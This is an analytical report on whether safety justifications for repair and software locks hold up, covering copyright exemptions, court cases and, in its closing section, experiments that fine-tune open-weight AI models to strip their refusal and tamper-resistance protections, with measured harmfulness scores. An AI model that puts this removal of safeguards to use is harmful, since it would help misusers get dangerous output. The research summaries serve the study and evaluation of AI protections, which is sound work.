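In 2015, farmers' advocates and digital rights groups sought exemptions to diagnose, repair and modify vehicles, including tractors. Deere and several carmakers objected that owners could make their machines unsafe or more polluting. The Environmental Protection Agency also opposed the request, because owners might increase emissions by altering engine software to gain power.

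The Librarian granted an exemption that October on the condition that owners did the work themselves, stayed out of entertainment and wireless data systems, and obeyed safety and emissions laws. Owners also had to wait a year before starting, which gave the agencies responsible for those laws time to prepare. In 2018 the Librarian dropped the condition that owners do the work themselves, and a further exemption in 2024 covered access to a vehicle's operating data.

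These conditions separated breaking the lock from making a dangerous modification. An owner could open the software to fix a fault but could still face penalties for disabling the emissions controls. This works reasonably well for tractors because an inspector can examine a machine and identify its owner. It would work less well for an AI model that thousands of people can download and alter in private.

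The exemption also didn't settle whether Deere had to share its repair software, a question that later went to court. But it shows that users can meet the burden of proof when they identify a particular machine, a lock and a lawful repair that the lock prevents. Vaguer requests are less successful. In 2024 petitioners asked for an exemption to repair all commercial and industrial equipment, but the U.S. Copyright Office recommended one only for equipment that prepares food in shops and restaurants.

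### The request to cover AI research

In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for permission to bypass access controls on generative AI models to study the models' biases. Supporters widened the request to "trustworthiness" research, which includes testing whether a model can be made to produce discriminatory, sexual or otherwise harmful material. An existing exemption covers security research, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that a researcher who finds that a model discriminates hasn't necessarily found a security flaw, and so may not be protected.

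NTIA supported the request. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research. The opponents were an app industry association, the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a group representing copyright owners. Among other things, they feared the exemption would extend to disc players with AI features.

The Register first narrowed the request to generative AI that a company runs as an online service, because all the evidence of obstruction came from such services. She found that the research was probably lawful under copyright law and called it socially important. She still recommended refusing the request, because the petitioners hadn't shown that section 1201 was preventing the research.

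She gave two reasons. The first was that the company controls the service. It can close a researcher's account for breaking its terms of use, and an exemption from copyright law would not stop it. Those terms forbid much of this testing, and researchers had told her that the risk of losing an account could be enough to deter them.

The second was that the researchers' methods didn't appear to break a lock in the legal sense. Someone who opens a new account after a ban still enters with a valid password, and most district courts that have considered the question say this isn't circumvention. Someone who spaces out requests to stay under a usage limit is complying with the limit. The Register also wasn't persuaded that wording a request to get past a model's safeguards gives the user access to a copyrighted work, since users of an online service may never reach the model's code.

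Some advocates called the refusal a partial win because this reasoning suggests that much of researchers' testing is already legal under section 1201, although a court could disagree. It didn't protect researchers' accounts. They can avoid that problem by studying open-weight models, and the petitioners cited work showing that independent testing had concentrated on Meta's models partly for this reason. As a result, outsiders know less about the models that only their vendors can run.

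The law did not require any vendor to show that a ban on testing prevents harm, so the U.S. Copyright Office's refusal is not evidence that AI vendors' limits make anyone safer. The Office said that its refusals were not judgments on the merits of the activity, and suggested that Congress might wish to act on AI research.

### The current round

The next set of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the office received 43 renewal petitions and announced on October 28, 2026 that the Register intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption but one. It grouped the contested renewal and the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' evidence is due on December 7, 2026, opponents' on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22. The petition deadline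 was in August 2026, so this round can produce an exemption for AI research only if someone requested one by then.

The contested exemption, which dates from 2021, covers the repair of medical devices. Opponents challenged it strongly enough that the Copyright Office will consider it as if it were new, so its supporters will have to prove their case again. Manufacturers had argued earlier that the exemption conflicted with federal policy on medical device cybersecurity. But according to Kerwin, a lawyer for the independent repairers' association, the FDA told the Copyright Office that it did not share the view that the exemption would endanger safety. That is useful evidence for the supporters, but the lack of data that the FDA described in 2018 could hurt them because they have to supply the evidence.

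### Who had to prove what

None of these bodies had figures comparing the harm from locked and unlocked products. The FTC expected makers to justify their locks, and they couldn't. If it had instead required independent shops to prove that their repairs were as safe as the makers', the shops would probably have failed too. Their best evidence was a Consumer Reports survey that found customers more satisfied with independent repairs than with factory service, but customers may not notice when a repair is dangerous.

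Manufacturers wanted the FDA to impose new rules on their competitors, but there wasn't enough evidence to justify a change. If independent repairers had needed the agency's permission to operate, the same lack of evidence could have kept them out of business. A similar default worked against the AI researchers. They persuaded the Copyright Office that their work was valuable and probably lawful, but they lost because they also had to prove that one particular law was the obstacle, and they didn't.

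It therefore makes sense to put the burden on whoever can most easily get the facts. For a phone, that is usually the maker, which sees the returns and warranty claims. For medical devices, hospitals and repair companies also hold much of the information. An AI vendor that runs its own service can count how often a limit blocks dangerous requests and how often it blocks harmless ones. Outside researchers can measure this only if the vendor lets them. The vendor loses that advantage once it releases a model's weights, because it can no longer see what people do with them.

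### Laws that restrict repair locks

Some legislatures have set rules without waiting for better data. Oregon's 2024 repair law restricts parts pairing, the use of software to tie a component to one device. For most consumer electronics first made and sold after January 1, 2025, a maker may not use pairing to stop a working replacement part from functioning, reduce the device's performance, or show misleading warnings about the part. An Oregon legislative committee had received the FTC's finding of scant evidence in 2023. Apple opposed the restriction, arguing that parts of unknown origin would undermine users' security, safety and privacy.

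Oregon's lawmakers addressed such concerns by exempting medical devices, cars and video game consoles from the law, and by not requiring makers to help anyone override an anti-theft lock without the owner's permission. New York's 2022 repair law addresses safety more directly by letting makers supply a whole assembly in place of a single component if installing the component wrongly would raise the risk of injury. Repair remains possible under this exception but can be more expensive, and repair advocates complained that makers could use it as a loophole.

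In 2024, the European Union adopted a directive on repair that member states had to apply from July 31, 2026. It covers products such as washing machines, refrigerators and phones. Manufacturers may not use contracts, hardware or software to impede the repair of these products unless "legitimate and objective factors" justify it, including the protection of intellectual property. They also may not impede independent repairers' use of second-hand or compatible parts that meet legal requirements such as product safety rules.

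The EU's 2023 batteries regulation deals with safety in more detail. From February 2027 it requires most portable devices to have batteries that users can replace, and it prohibits software that interferes with the replacement. If a device is washable and mainly for use around water, its maker may reserve the job for independent professionals, but not for itself, and only where this is necessary to keep the user and the device safe.

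Oregon's approach is easier to enforce, because a court only has to check whether a part works and whether the product is on the list of exceptions. The EU directive, which has applied only since July, is more flexible because a maker can defend a lock that lawmakers did not foresee, but it leaves courts to decide which reasons are good enough.

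## Court cases on safety reasons for locks

The FTC based its repair report on what manufacturers chose to send. A court can make a company hand over internal documents and its executives testify under oath, so lawsuits ought to be a better way to find out whether a safety reason is genuine. In practice, judges have often decided these cases without settling whether the hazard was real, by looking at how the company behaved, whether its reasons were consistent, and whether it could have protected people some other way.

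### Hilti and the rival nails

Hilti makes guns that use explosive cartridges to fire nails into concrete and steel. In the 1980s two British companies, Eurofix and Bauco, sold nails that fitted these guns. Hilti held patents on the strips that hold the cartridges and made the strips harder to get for customers who wanted other companies' nails. It also refused to honour guarantees on guns used with those nails. In 1987 the European Commission fined Hilti 6 million ecus (the unit that preceded the euro) for abusing a dominant position.

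Hilti argued in its defence that rival nails were dangerous. In December 1991 the European Court of First Instance rejected this defence without deciding whether the nails were dangerous. Britain had laws against selling dangerous products and authorities to enforce them, and Hilti had never asked those authorities to act. The court did not accept Hilti's explanation that an official complaint would have hurt its rivals more than its own measures did. It held that it is not a dominant company's job to remove products from the market because it considers them, rightly or wrongly, to be dangerous. Hilti lost its appeal in 1994.

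Hilti's failure to complain to safety inspectors is useful evidence about its motive, because a company that thinks a product could kill a builder would normally report it. The wider principle, that public authorities should police danger, depends on there being authorities able to do it. The principle also concerns a company acting against other companies' products, so the judgment has little relevance to an AI vendor that stops its own model from writing malware. It is more relevant to a vendor that forbids customers to train competing models and defends the ban by saying those models would be unsafe.

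### Kodak and the quality of repairs

Kodak sold copiers and microfilm equipment. In the mid-1980s it stopped supplying parts to independent repair companies, which had been undercutting its own service. The companies sued. Kodak said it wanted to guarantee good repairs, since customers would blame its machines for breakdowns caused by bad mechanics. It also argued that it couldn't overcharge for repairs, because buyers who expected expensive service would choose another brand.

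In *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the case should go to trial. It reasoned that buyers might not be able to work out what a machine would cost over its lifetime, and that existing owners would find it expensive to switch. The court also noted that Kodak's two arguments conflicted, because they described customers who could forecast years of repair bills but could not tell a bad machine from a bad repair. Kodak also still sold parts to customers who repaired their own machines, although an untrained owner could damage a copier at least as badly as an independent mechanic.

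In 1995 a jury found for the repair companies, and in 1997 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld most of the verdict. By then Kodak was also defending its policy as an exercise of its patent rights. The court presumed this reason was legitimate but let the jury reject it as a pretext. Kodak's parts manager had testified that he did not think about patents when the policy began, and only 65 of the thousands of parts had patents.

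Another appeals court, the Federal Circuit, took the opposite view in a similar case about Xerox in 2000. It declined to consider a patent owner's motive for refusing to sell patented parts, except in a few situations such as fraud on the patent office. Whether a company's private reasons affect the outcome can therefore depend on which court hears the case.

### Toner cartridges and garage doors

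In 2004, two American appeals courts decided cases in which manufacturers defended a lock using section 1201 of copyright law, which bans breaking locks on copyrighted works.

Lexmark sold discounted toner cartridges on condition that customers returned them to Lexmark after one use. The printer would not work unless a chip on the cartridge sent the right response. Static Control sold a chip that imitated Lexmark's, so that other companies could refill the cartridges. In *Lexmark v. Static Control*, the Sixth Circuit lifted an order that had stopped those sales. The court reasoned that anyone who owned the printer could already read the software in its memory, so the chip controlled only whether the printer would print, not access to a copyrighted work. It also found that the small program on the cartridge probably had no copyright protection.

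Lexmark made no safety argument, but Chamberlain, a maker of garage door openers, argued that its lock was for security. Its openers used a code that changed each time, which Chamberlain said stopped burglars from recording the signal and replaying it. Skylink sold a universal remote control that worked with these openers anyway. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink*, the Federal Circuit pointed out that none of Chamberlain's witnesses knew first-hand of any such burglary or had seen data showing a problem. Skylink said the changing code was meant to stop passing aircraft from opening doors by accident. The court did not need to decide who was right. It ruled for Skylink because buyers of a door opener may use the software inside it, and opening your own garage does not infringe anyone's copyright. The Ninth Circuit disagreed with part of this reasoning in 2010, holding that section 1201 can apply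 even when breaking the lock leads to no infringement.

The 2004 rulings left makers free to build locks but kept them from using copyright law against someone who got past one. Lexmark and Chamberlain could still design better locks, and if no one got past those, customers would be no better off than before.

### Apple's App Store

The court was much more receptive to a security reason in *Epic v. Apple*. iPhone owners in the United States can install apps only from Apple's App Store, where Apple reviews every app and takes a commission of up to 30% on digital purchases. Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, sued in 2020 to end these rules. After a trial without a jury, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found in September 2021 that Apple's security reasons for controlling distribution were genuine, and she ruled against Epic on all its federal antitrust claims.

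Apple could compare its locked iPhone with Android phones, which are similar but let owners install apps from outside the official store. Third-party data indicated that iPhones had much less malware. Epic's security expert replied that the iPhone's operating system provides most of the protection by confining each app to its own data, wherever the app came from. The judge accepted much of this. But human reviewers can sometimes catch apps that trick their users, such as a fake banking app that asks for a password, which an operating system can't easily recognise.

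There was also good evidence that buyers wanted the protection. Epic's own chief executive, Tim Sweeney, testified that he used an iPhone partly for its better security and privacy. Apple had the rule from the App Store's opening in 2008, when few people owned iPhones. An early rule like this fits a security purpose better than one introduced after customers are committed, as Kodak's was.

Apple's head of software, Craig Federighi, testified that Macs, whose owners can download programs from anywhere, had an unacceptable amount of malware. The judge gave this little weight because Federighi had said before the trial that he had no data comparing malware on Macs and iPhones, and because Apple had always told customers that Macs were safe. Epic also produced a 2010 email in which Steve Jobs wanted to tie Apple's products together to lock customers in further. Apple still won, because a company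 can have a real security reason for a restriction and also want the income from it.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the result in April 2023 under the rule of reason. Under this test, the plaintiff must first show that a restriction harms competition. The defendant must then show that the restriction has a benefit, and the plaintiff can try to show that a less restrictive rule would provide the same benefit. If the plaintiff can't, the court weighs the harm against the benefit. Epic proposed the system Apple uses on Macs as a less restrictive rule. Apple scans Mac programs for malware but lets people download them from other sources. Epic failed to show that this system would protect iPhone users equally well without human review. It also failed to explain how Apple would be paid if its reviewers checked apps for other app stores too.

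Later rulings concerned payments and did not change the security finding. Epic had won one claim under California law, against a rule that stopped developers from telling users about cheaper ways to pay. Apple responded in 2024 by charging up to 27% on purchases made through links to other websites and showing users a warning screen first. In internal messages, an employee recommended the phrase "external website" for the warning because it sounded scary and executives would love it. Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt of court in April 2025. The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding that December but found that her ban on all commissions for such purchases went too far. Apple had therefore used the language of security to protect its income from this rule, even though its security reason for the earlier one was genuine.

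The EU's Digital Markets Act has made Apple allow other app stores on iPhones since March 2024. Apple checks the apps in those stores with automated scans and human review, which is close to the alternative that Epic couldn't prove would work. A few years of European malware figures, which the American courts didn't have, could show whether Epic was right.

### Deere's two repair tools

The dispute over John Deere's farm machinery produced the most detailed public record of a company's reasons for a repair lock. A large tractor or combine harvester can contain 20 or more small computers, and a mechanic needs special software to diagnose many faults or make a new part work. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2025), which five states joined, describes two versions of Deere's software. Authorised dealers got the full version, Service ADVISOR, while farmers and independent mechanics could get only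 a reduced one, Customer Service ADVISOR.

| | Dealers' tool | Customers' tool |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic information | Full | Limited |
| Tests and calibrations | All | Some |
| Reprogramming a machine's computers, for example after fitting a new part | Yes | No |
| Deere's database of known faults and its help desk | Yes | No |
| Price | Blacked out in the public complaint | $3,160 for the first year, then $2,560 a year |

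Some repairs were therefore impossible without a dealer, and owners often couldn't tell which ones in advance. The FTC found 2,958 fault codes that required a dealer, but only 185 of them (about 6%) came with a message telling the owner to contact one. An owner might pay an independent mechanic and then have to pay a dealer too. This uncertainty probably sent dealers some work that others could have done. It also made a machine's lifetime cost hard to estimate, which is what mattered in the Kodak case.

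### The documents about parts and pollution

According to the FTC, the reduced tool protected Deere's sales of parts. Independent mechanics and farmers often fit cheaper parts from other makers, while Deere's dealers use its own parts almost exclusively. Around 2015 Deere began a programme called "Win in Aftermarket", and its internal documents described the aims as "Capture the Service" and "Control the Wrench". An executive wrote that once a machine was in the shop, "we can control the parts". The public version of the complaint blacks out nearly all the figures for parts income, so outsiders cannot tell how much Deere earned from parts.

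An employee wrote that the tool for customers would cost too much for nearly everyone, "but then we can't be accused of not making it available". The employee added that, in the company's experience, the tool reduced complaints about being "held captive" without reducing dealers' service business.

The FTC called Deere's safety, environmental and intellectual property reasons pretexts. It quoted a dealer who described environmental compliance as "the magic bullet" against repair laws, and an employee who said the company's strategy against such laws was the Clean Air Act. These remarks show that the dealer and the employee found the environmental argument useful, but it could still be true.

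Two other allegations are more damaging because they don't depend on anyone's motive. One is that Deere's employees knew of Environmental Protection Agency guidance that makers should offer independent mechanics and owners the same emissions repair tools as dealers. The other is that reprogramming with the dealers' tool only installs software that Deere supplies, and does not let a mechanic alter that software or see its source code. If the second is right, giving farmers the tool would not by itself have let them rewrite an engine's emissions controls, which regulators had worried about during the tractor exemption.

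In its formal reply, Deere (2025) denied breaking the law and said that the complaint took its documents out of context. It argued that it limited access to its tools because of concerns that included customers' safety, security and the environment. The reply did not include accident figures or other evidence, because it only had to state a defence. The complaint was also one-sided, since the FTC's lawyers chose which sentences to quote from a very large number of documents. A trial would have let each side question the people who wrote them.

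### The June 2025 ruling

Farmers had sued Deere in 2022, and the same judge, Iain Johnston, heard their case and the government's. In March 2025 Deere asked him to throw out the government's case without a trial. At that stage a judge assumes that everything in the complaint is true and decides only whether the conduct it describes would break the law. Johnston had already refused to throw out the farmers' case, and he refused again on June 9 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025).

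Deere argued that nobody could be locked in by restrictions that had existed for decades and that everyone knew about. Johnston replied that even a farmer who knew about them might not know how often repairs would need the dealers' tool, how far away the nearest dealer would be, or how much extra Deere's parts would cost. He also doubted that the government needed to meet the Kodak test. Kodak had little power in the copier market, whereas the government alleged that Deere dominated the market for large tractors and combines.

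Deere also said that it could not monopolise repairs because independent dealers did them. Johnston thought it was enough that Deere could control prices or exclude competitors, which it allegedly did by choosing who got the tool.

Judge Johnston did not decide whether Deere's safety reasons were genuine, so his ruling can't be cited as a finding that they were false. American companies, even monopolists, can generally choose whom to deal with, unless their purpose is to create or maintain a monopoly. Deere's purpose could therefore have decided the case, but Johnston wrote that he could not possibly ascertain it yet. He added that the government would probably have to sharpen its theories and would need admissible evidence to get to trial.

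### The $99 million settlement with farmers

In August 2025 the farmers' economic expert, Russell Lamb, submitted an estimate that the restrictions had led to overcharges of between $190 million and $387.3 million, according to *Deere Settles Repair Lawsuit for $99M* (2026) by the farm news service DTN. Lamb used a yardstick method, which compares what customers paid with prices in a similar market that lacks the restriction. The result depends on how similar that market is, and the top of the range is about twice the bottom. The estimate came from one side's expert, and the case settled before it could be tested at trial.

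Deere agreed to pay $99 million and to provide, for ten years, the digital tools needed for maintenance, diagnosis and repair. Announcing the deal in April, Deere (2026) stressed that it ended the case "with no finding of wrongdoing". According to the National Agricultural Law Center, the money is for people who paid Deere or its dealers to repair large farm equipment after January 10, 2018. The group has more than 200,000 members, so if everyone claimed, the average payment would be less than $500 before legal fees.

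The farmers' lawyers said that the fund would recover 26% to 53% of the overcharge, compared with a typical 5% to 15%, according to DTN's *Deere Planned Settlement Clears Hurdle* (2026). An *Objection to settlement* puts the fund's real value at $48 million to $79 million and the recovery at 4.1% to 13.9%. Much of the gap arises because the lawyers compare the fund with the farmers' alleged loss, while the objection compares it with what they could have won at trial. US antitrust law gives winning plaintiffs three times their losses, and the objection's percentages match Lamb's range multiplied by three.

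Johnston gave the settlement preliminary approval on May 18, 2026. A hearing on whether the deal is fair to the farmers was due in October. In August he approved an amended version and rescheduled the hearing for January 19, 2027, according to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026). Objections were due by December 4, 2026. Jared Wilson, a Missouri farmer and former lead plaintiff in the case, objected that the compensation is too low. Johnston has already called the deal fair and reasonable, so he will probably give it final approval.

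### The settlement with the government

On July 8, 2026, Deere also settled with the FTC and the five states. According to the FTC, for ten years Deere must offer farmers and independent mechanics repair resources equivalent to those its dealers get. These resources must cover reprogramming, pairing new parts with a machine, and restarting a machine that has shut itself down because of an emissions fault. Deere must also offer new tools once more than half of its US dealers have them. Dealers may not retaliate against customers who do their own repairs.

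Equal access would mean little if hardly anyone could pay for it, as the employee's remark about the earlier tool suggests, so the order requires "fair and reasonable" terms. Paul, Weiss' *FTC Settles Right to Repair Monopolization Case Against Deere* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the factors considered, including what dealers pay, what other manufacturers charge, and whether owners and mechanics can afford the tools. The farmers and Deere later agreed that the repair terms in both settlements mean the same thing.

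The order has legal force only once the judge signs it, and the FTC still listed the case as pending in late July. 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* describes this deal as strong enough to make a difference, unlike earlier ones, which changed little. But *Deere Settlement Is a Win for the Right to Repair* (Lipton, 2026) reports that the deal raised questions about why the government did not go to trial. The FTC's chairman had voted against suing. Ferguson (2026) argued that the lawsuit had interrupted settlement talks that could have helped farmers sooner.

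Because both cases settled, no court ruled on Deere's justifications. A company can settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial, so Deere's agreement to share the tools isn't an admission that sharing them is safe. The settlements do make it possible to test the safety claim. If farmers and independent mechanics use the full tools for ten years and neither accidents nor illegal emissions increase, the safety case for the lock was weak. But the published terms don't require anyone to collect those figures.

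The tools would also have to be widely used. *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a WIRED report that Deere's newer self-repair service had about a thousand daily users after a year, while American farms have some 1.8 million Deere machines. Most machines don't need repairs on a given day, so the daily figure understates how many owners rely on the service. WIRED's reporter also found that Deere was struggling to make customers aware of it.

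### How judges test a safety reason

No court has set a single test for safety locks, but judges repeatedly ask whether the company has shown a hazard. Apple had figures from a comparable product without the lock, while Chamberlain could not cite a single burglary. An AI vendor could meet this standard by comparing how often similar groups of users misuse a model with and without the limit.

A real hazard does not justify a lock that does little to reduce it. Kodak's policy let untrained owners make repairs that it stopped professional mechanics from making. Apple's human review, by contrast, caught a kind of fraud that its other protections missed.

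Courts have asked about less restrictive alternatives since at least 1936, when the Supreme Court considered IBM's demand that customers who leased its machines also buy its punch cards. IBM said that badly made cards would cause errors. The Court answered that IBM could tell customers what specifications the cards had to meet, and noted that the US government already made its own cards for the machines without trouble.

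The result of a case can depend on which side has to prove that an alternative works. Epic had to prove this in its case against Apple, and lost. Epic also sued Google over the Android app store, and a jury found for Epic in 2023. The judge's order of October 2024 let Google screen rival app stores for security, but Google would have to prove that its requirements were strictly necessary and narrowly tailored if anyone challenged them. The two companies later asked the judge to change parts of the order. Placing the burden of proof on the vendor would also suit cases about AI vendors that run their own services, because they hold most of the facts.

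Internal documents are most useful when they show what a company considered while designing a lock. If nobody mentioned safety until customers complained, the safety reason is probably a pretext. Documents that show an interest in income prove much less, because nearly every company has them. Internal documents are also important when they contradict a specific claim, for example if a vendor said that a limit stops cyberattacks but its own tests had found that it didn't.

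### What lawsuits leave out

Courts work slowly. Deere's dealers had the full repair tool from about 1999, farmers sued in 2022, and the hearing on their compensation is in 2027. In the Kodak dispute, the verdict came about ten years after the change in policy. An AI model may be obsolete within a year, so a judgment about a limit on one model would mostly matter as a precedent for others.

The locks that reach court aren't typical, because a case requires someone angry enough to sue and able to pay for it. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that disputes that reach a verdict tend to be close, because people settle when the outcome is obvious. How often makers win is therefore a poor guide to how many locks are justified.

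The most serious limitation for AI is that competition law was not designed to weigh danger to the public. In 1978 an engineers' society that forbade its members to compete on price argued before the US Supreme Court that price competition would lead to cheap, unsafe buildings. The court rejected this defence because the law assumes that competition is good and only Congress can make exceptions. That case involved an agreement among competitors, and courts treat a single company's lock more leniently. But even when Apple won, security counted as a benefit because iPhone buyers wanted it.

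This reasoning fits badly with limits that protect strangers, because buyers may dislike them. A court could uphold a lock that reassures customers even if it prevents no harm to anyone else, and could strike down one that prevents a great deal of harm. If customers sued an AI vendor over a limit on fine-tuning, the judge would hear from people who had lost money because of it, but probably not from anyone it had protected, because people never find out that such a limit spared them a cyberattack.

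## Experiments on whether limits inside AI models hold

Researchers can test a limit more directly than courts can, by trying to remove it. The result bears on whether the limit is justified as well as whether it is secure, because a limit that most misusers can get past protects hardly anyone but still fully restricts honest customers. For example, a clinic that respects its licence and has no machine-learning staff will be stopped by a limit that a determined criminal can get past.

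Researchers typically test a protection by taking a model whose weights they have, training it further on material its maker wanted kept out, and measuring how much training it takes before the protection fails. They count this training in tokens of text or in steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write that people who invent protections often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while in other researchers' tests the best withstand only several hundred steps. Part of this gap may come from the units, since 300 steps of 16 examples each amount to 4,800 examples. To compare protections fairly, researchers have to put them all through the same tests.

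### Training a model to keep refusing

Many protections for downloadable models consist of extra training near the end of development. Circuit breaking, for example, trains the model so that a harmful request scrambles its internal processing. Another method, TAR, simulates tampering during training so that the model learns to withstand it.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, against nine kinds of tampering. Five were versions of one Llama model to which other researchers had added protections. The team scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which measures how compliant, specific and convincing an answer is. For each model and kind of tampering, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro,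 a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. Without this limit, a model could count as dangerous even if tampering had made it compliant but much less capable.

All 21 models scored above 0.74 after the worst tampering. Only two of the five protected versions showed even partial improvement.

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MMLU-Pro score before tampering | Worst harmfulness after tampering |
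|---|---|---|
| No added protection | about 0.45 | 0.88 |
| CRL, an extension of circuit breaking | about 0.45 | 0.87 |
| TAR | about 0.18 | 0.76 |

TAR reduced the worst harmfulness the most, but the model had lost more than half of its general score before any tampering. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and some came from not following the requested answer format. CRL preserved the model's ability but did almost nothing against deliberate tampering. It was more useful against accidental harm, since average harmfulness after fine-tuning on harmless data was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it.

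Hossain and colleagues then themselves applied seven protections to each of three models. TAR again did slightly better than the others, lowering average harmfulness after malicious tampering from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model, but it had no effect on the other two. With four other protections, scores stayed within 0.04 of the unprotected score on the two models for which the team gives that comparison. The remaining two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' general scores below 0.1 and still left harmfulness at 0.70 or more.

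The protections worked better against weaker tampering. When the team allowed at most 64 steps and made only 2% of the training data harmful, a protection called Booster, with its settings adjusted, reduced one model's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07, but another model's harmfulness was still 0.41. Against full-strength tampering, neither Booster nor TAR got any model below 0.82, even with adjusted settings. These protections may therefore be worth having against carelessness or a half-hearted attempt, but they are poor grounds for telling the public that a powerful model is safe to release.

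### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model trained to refuse questions about a subject it has already learned usually still holds the knowledge in its weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep the knowledge out from the beginning. The team, which included researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the data unfiltered for one model and, for the others, removed most of the biology that might help someone make a weapon.

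The filter had two stages. The first searched for words on a blocklist, which another AI model had compiled from about 24,000 biology documents. Roughly 92% of the training documents contained too few of these words to need further checking. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, could then check the rest and restore the harmless ones. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. Running both stages took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

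To avoid handling real weapons instructions, O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology. A model can get 46% of the original questions right just by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a second test in which the model never saw the choices together.

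The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times what the best protections added after training withstood. Another test matters more to honest customers. When the team fine-tuned the filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the models' scores on the dangerous subject did not rise, whereas circuit breaking quickly stopped working. A law firm could fine-tune a filtered model on contracts without accidentally making it more dangerous.

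O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability on tests unrelated to biology, including those of general knowledge, common sense and reading. But their models were weaker than popular models of the same size, and a standard test can miss a small gap in a specialist field. They designed the filter to remove too much rather than too little, so biologists would be most likely to notice any loss.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the team supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but every protection failed when the team both supplied the passage and trained the models further. The extra danger may be small if a person could have found and read the same passage, though a model might still explain it to someone who couldn't understand it.

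Filtering also seems to work on knowledge but not on attitudes. Other researchers found that removing toxic text from training data didn't reliably make models harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be abusive without precise knowledge, while technical facts come from a few documents that a filter can find.

O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about whether 10,000 steps is enough, since anyone able to run 100 steps can run a few thousand more for very little money. They hope that good training data will be hard to get. The WMDP material cost more than $200,000 to make, so a misuser might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help. In a later survey, Casper and colleagues, including O'Brien, are less hopeful. They note that the training itself may cost only tens of dollars and that nobody knows how much of an obstacle the data would be.

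Later results are mixed. Casper and colleagues report that filtering was ineffective in one test on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and they suspect that success depends on details that developers rarely publish. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that removing viral proteins from the training data made biology models worse at viral proteins without harming their performance on other proteins. The effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging because larger models are the greater worry. The paper still describes safeguarding open-weight models as "an unsolved problem".

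Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by training a model away from a subject while it learned everything else. At 1 billion parameters, a model trained this way needed over 20 times as much further training on medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model limited by filtering alone. Medicine was a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, but a vendor could also use the technique commercially, by leaving medicine out of its free model and selling another that includes it.

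Even so, filtering is much less restrictive than a lock on all fine-tuning. Customers can still copy the model, adapt it and take it elsewhere, so the vendor gains little lock-in. Where filtering works, a vendor has a weaker safety argument for the broader lock. Filtering suits biology because the dangerous knowledge is fairly separate from the rest. It may suit hacking much less, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

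### Models that only the maker can adapt

Non-transferable learning makes a model perform badly on forbidden data, but *SOPHON* (2024) points out that it doesn't keep the model bad at the forbidden task if someone fine-tunes it. *SOPHON* was an early attempt to make the limit last through fine-tuning. The maker has to choose beforehand which tasks it considers inappropriate.

*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement by making a model hard to adapt to anything. Early in training, the method selects 70% of the parameters and trains only those from then on. The maker publishes all the weights but keeps the list of selected parameters, called the mask, private. Someone who fine-tunes the model without the mask also changes the other 30%, which disrupts what the model has learned. Customers who receive the mask can avoid this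 by training only the selected parameters.

One task, tested on a model with 1.1 billion parameters, was to decide whether a sentence answers a question, which guessing gets right about half the time. Fine-tuning raised an unprotected model's accuracy from 51% to 79% but the protected model's only to 64%, so the lock removed a little more than half of the gain. Customers with the mask generally did as well as or better than those without it, but the mask made up for only part of the loss.

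Wang and colleagues say they want this because people could retrain a released model on harmful material, and because users who adapt a free model cheaply end up "capturing value that would otherwise belong to the original trainer". The same mask serves both aims, and the maker could give it to a hospital after a safety check or to whoever pays.

Their experiments support the commercial aim better than the safety aim. All the fine-tuning tasks were ordinary, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, so the results show that the lock hinders legitimate fine-tuning but not that it would stop someone from restoring a dangerous ability the model already has, which may take much less training than learning a new task. Wang and colleagues argue that an outsider couldn't work out the mask from the weights' behaviour, but independent researchers would have to test that claim before anyone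 relied on it.

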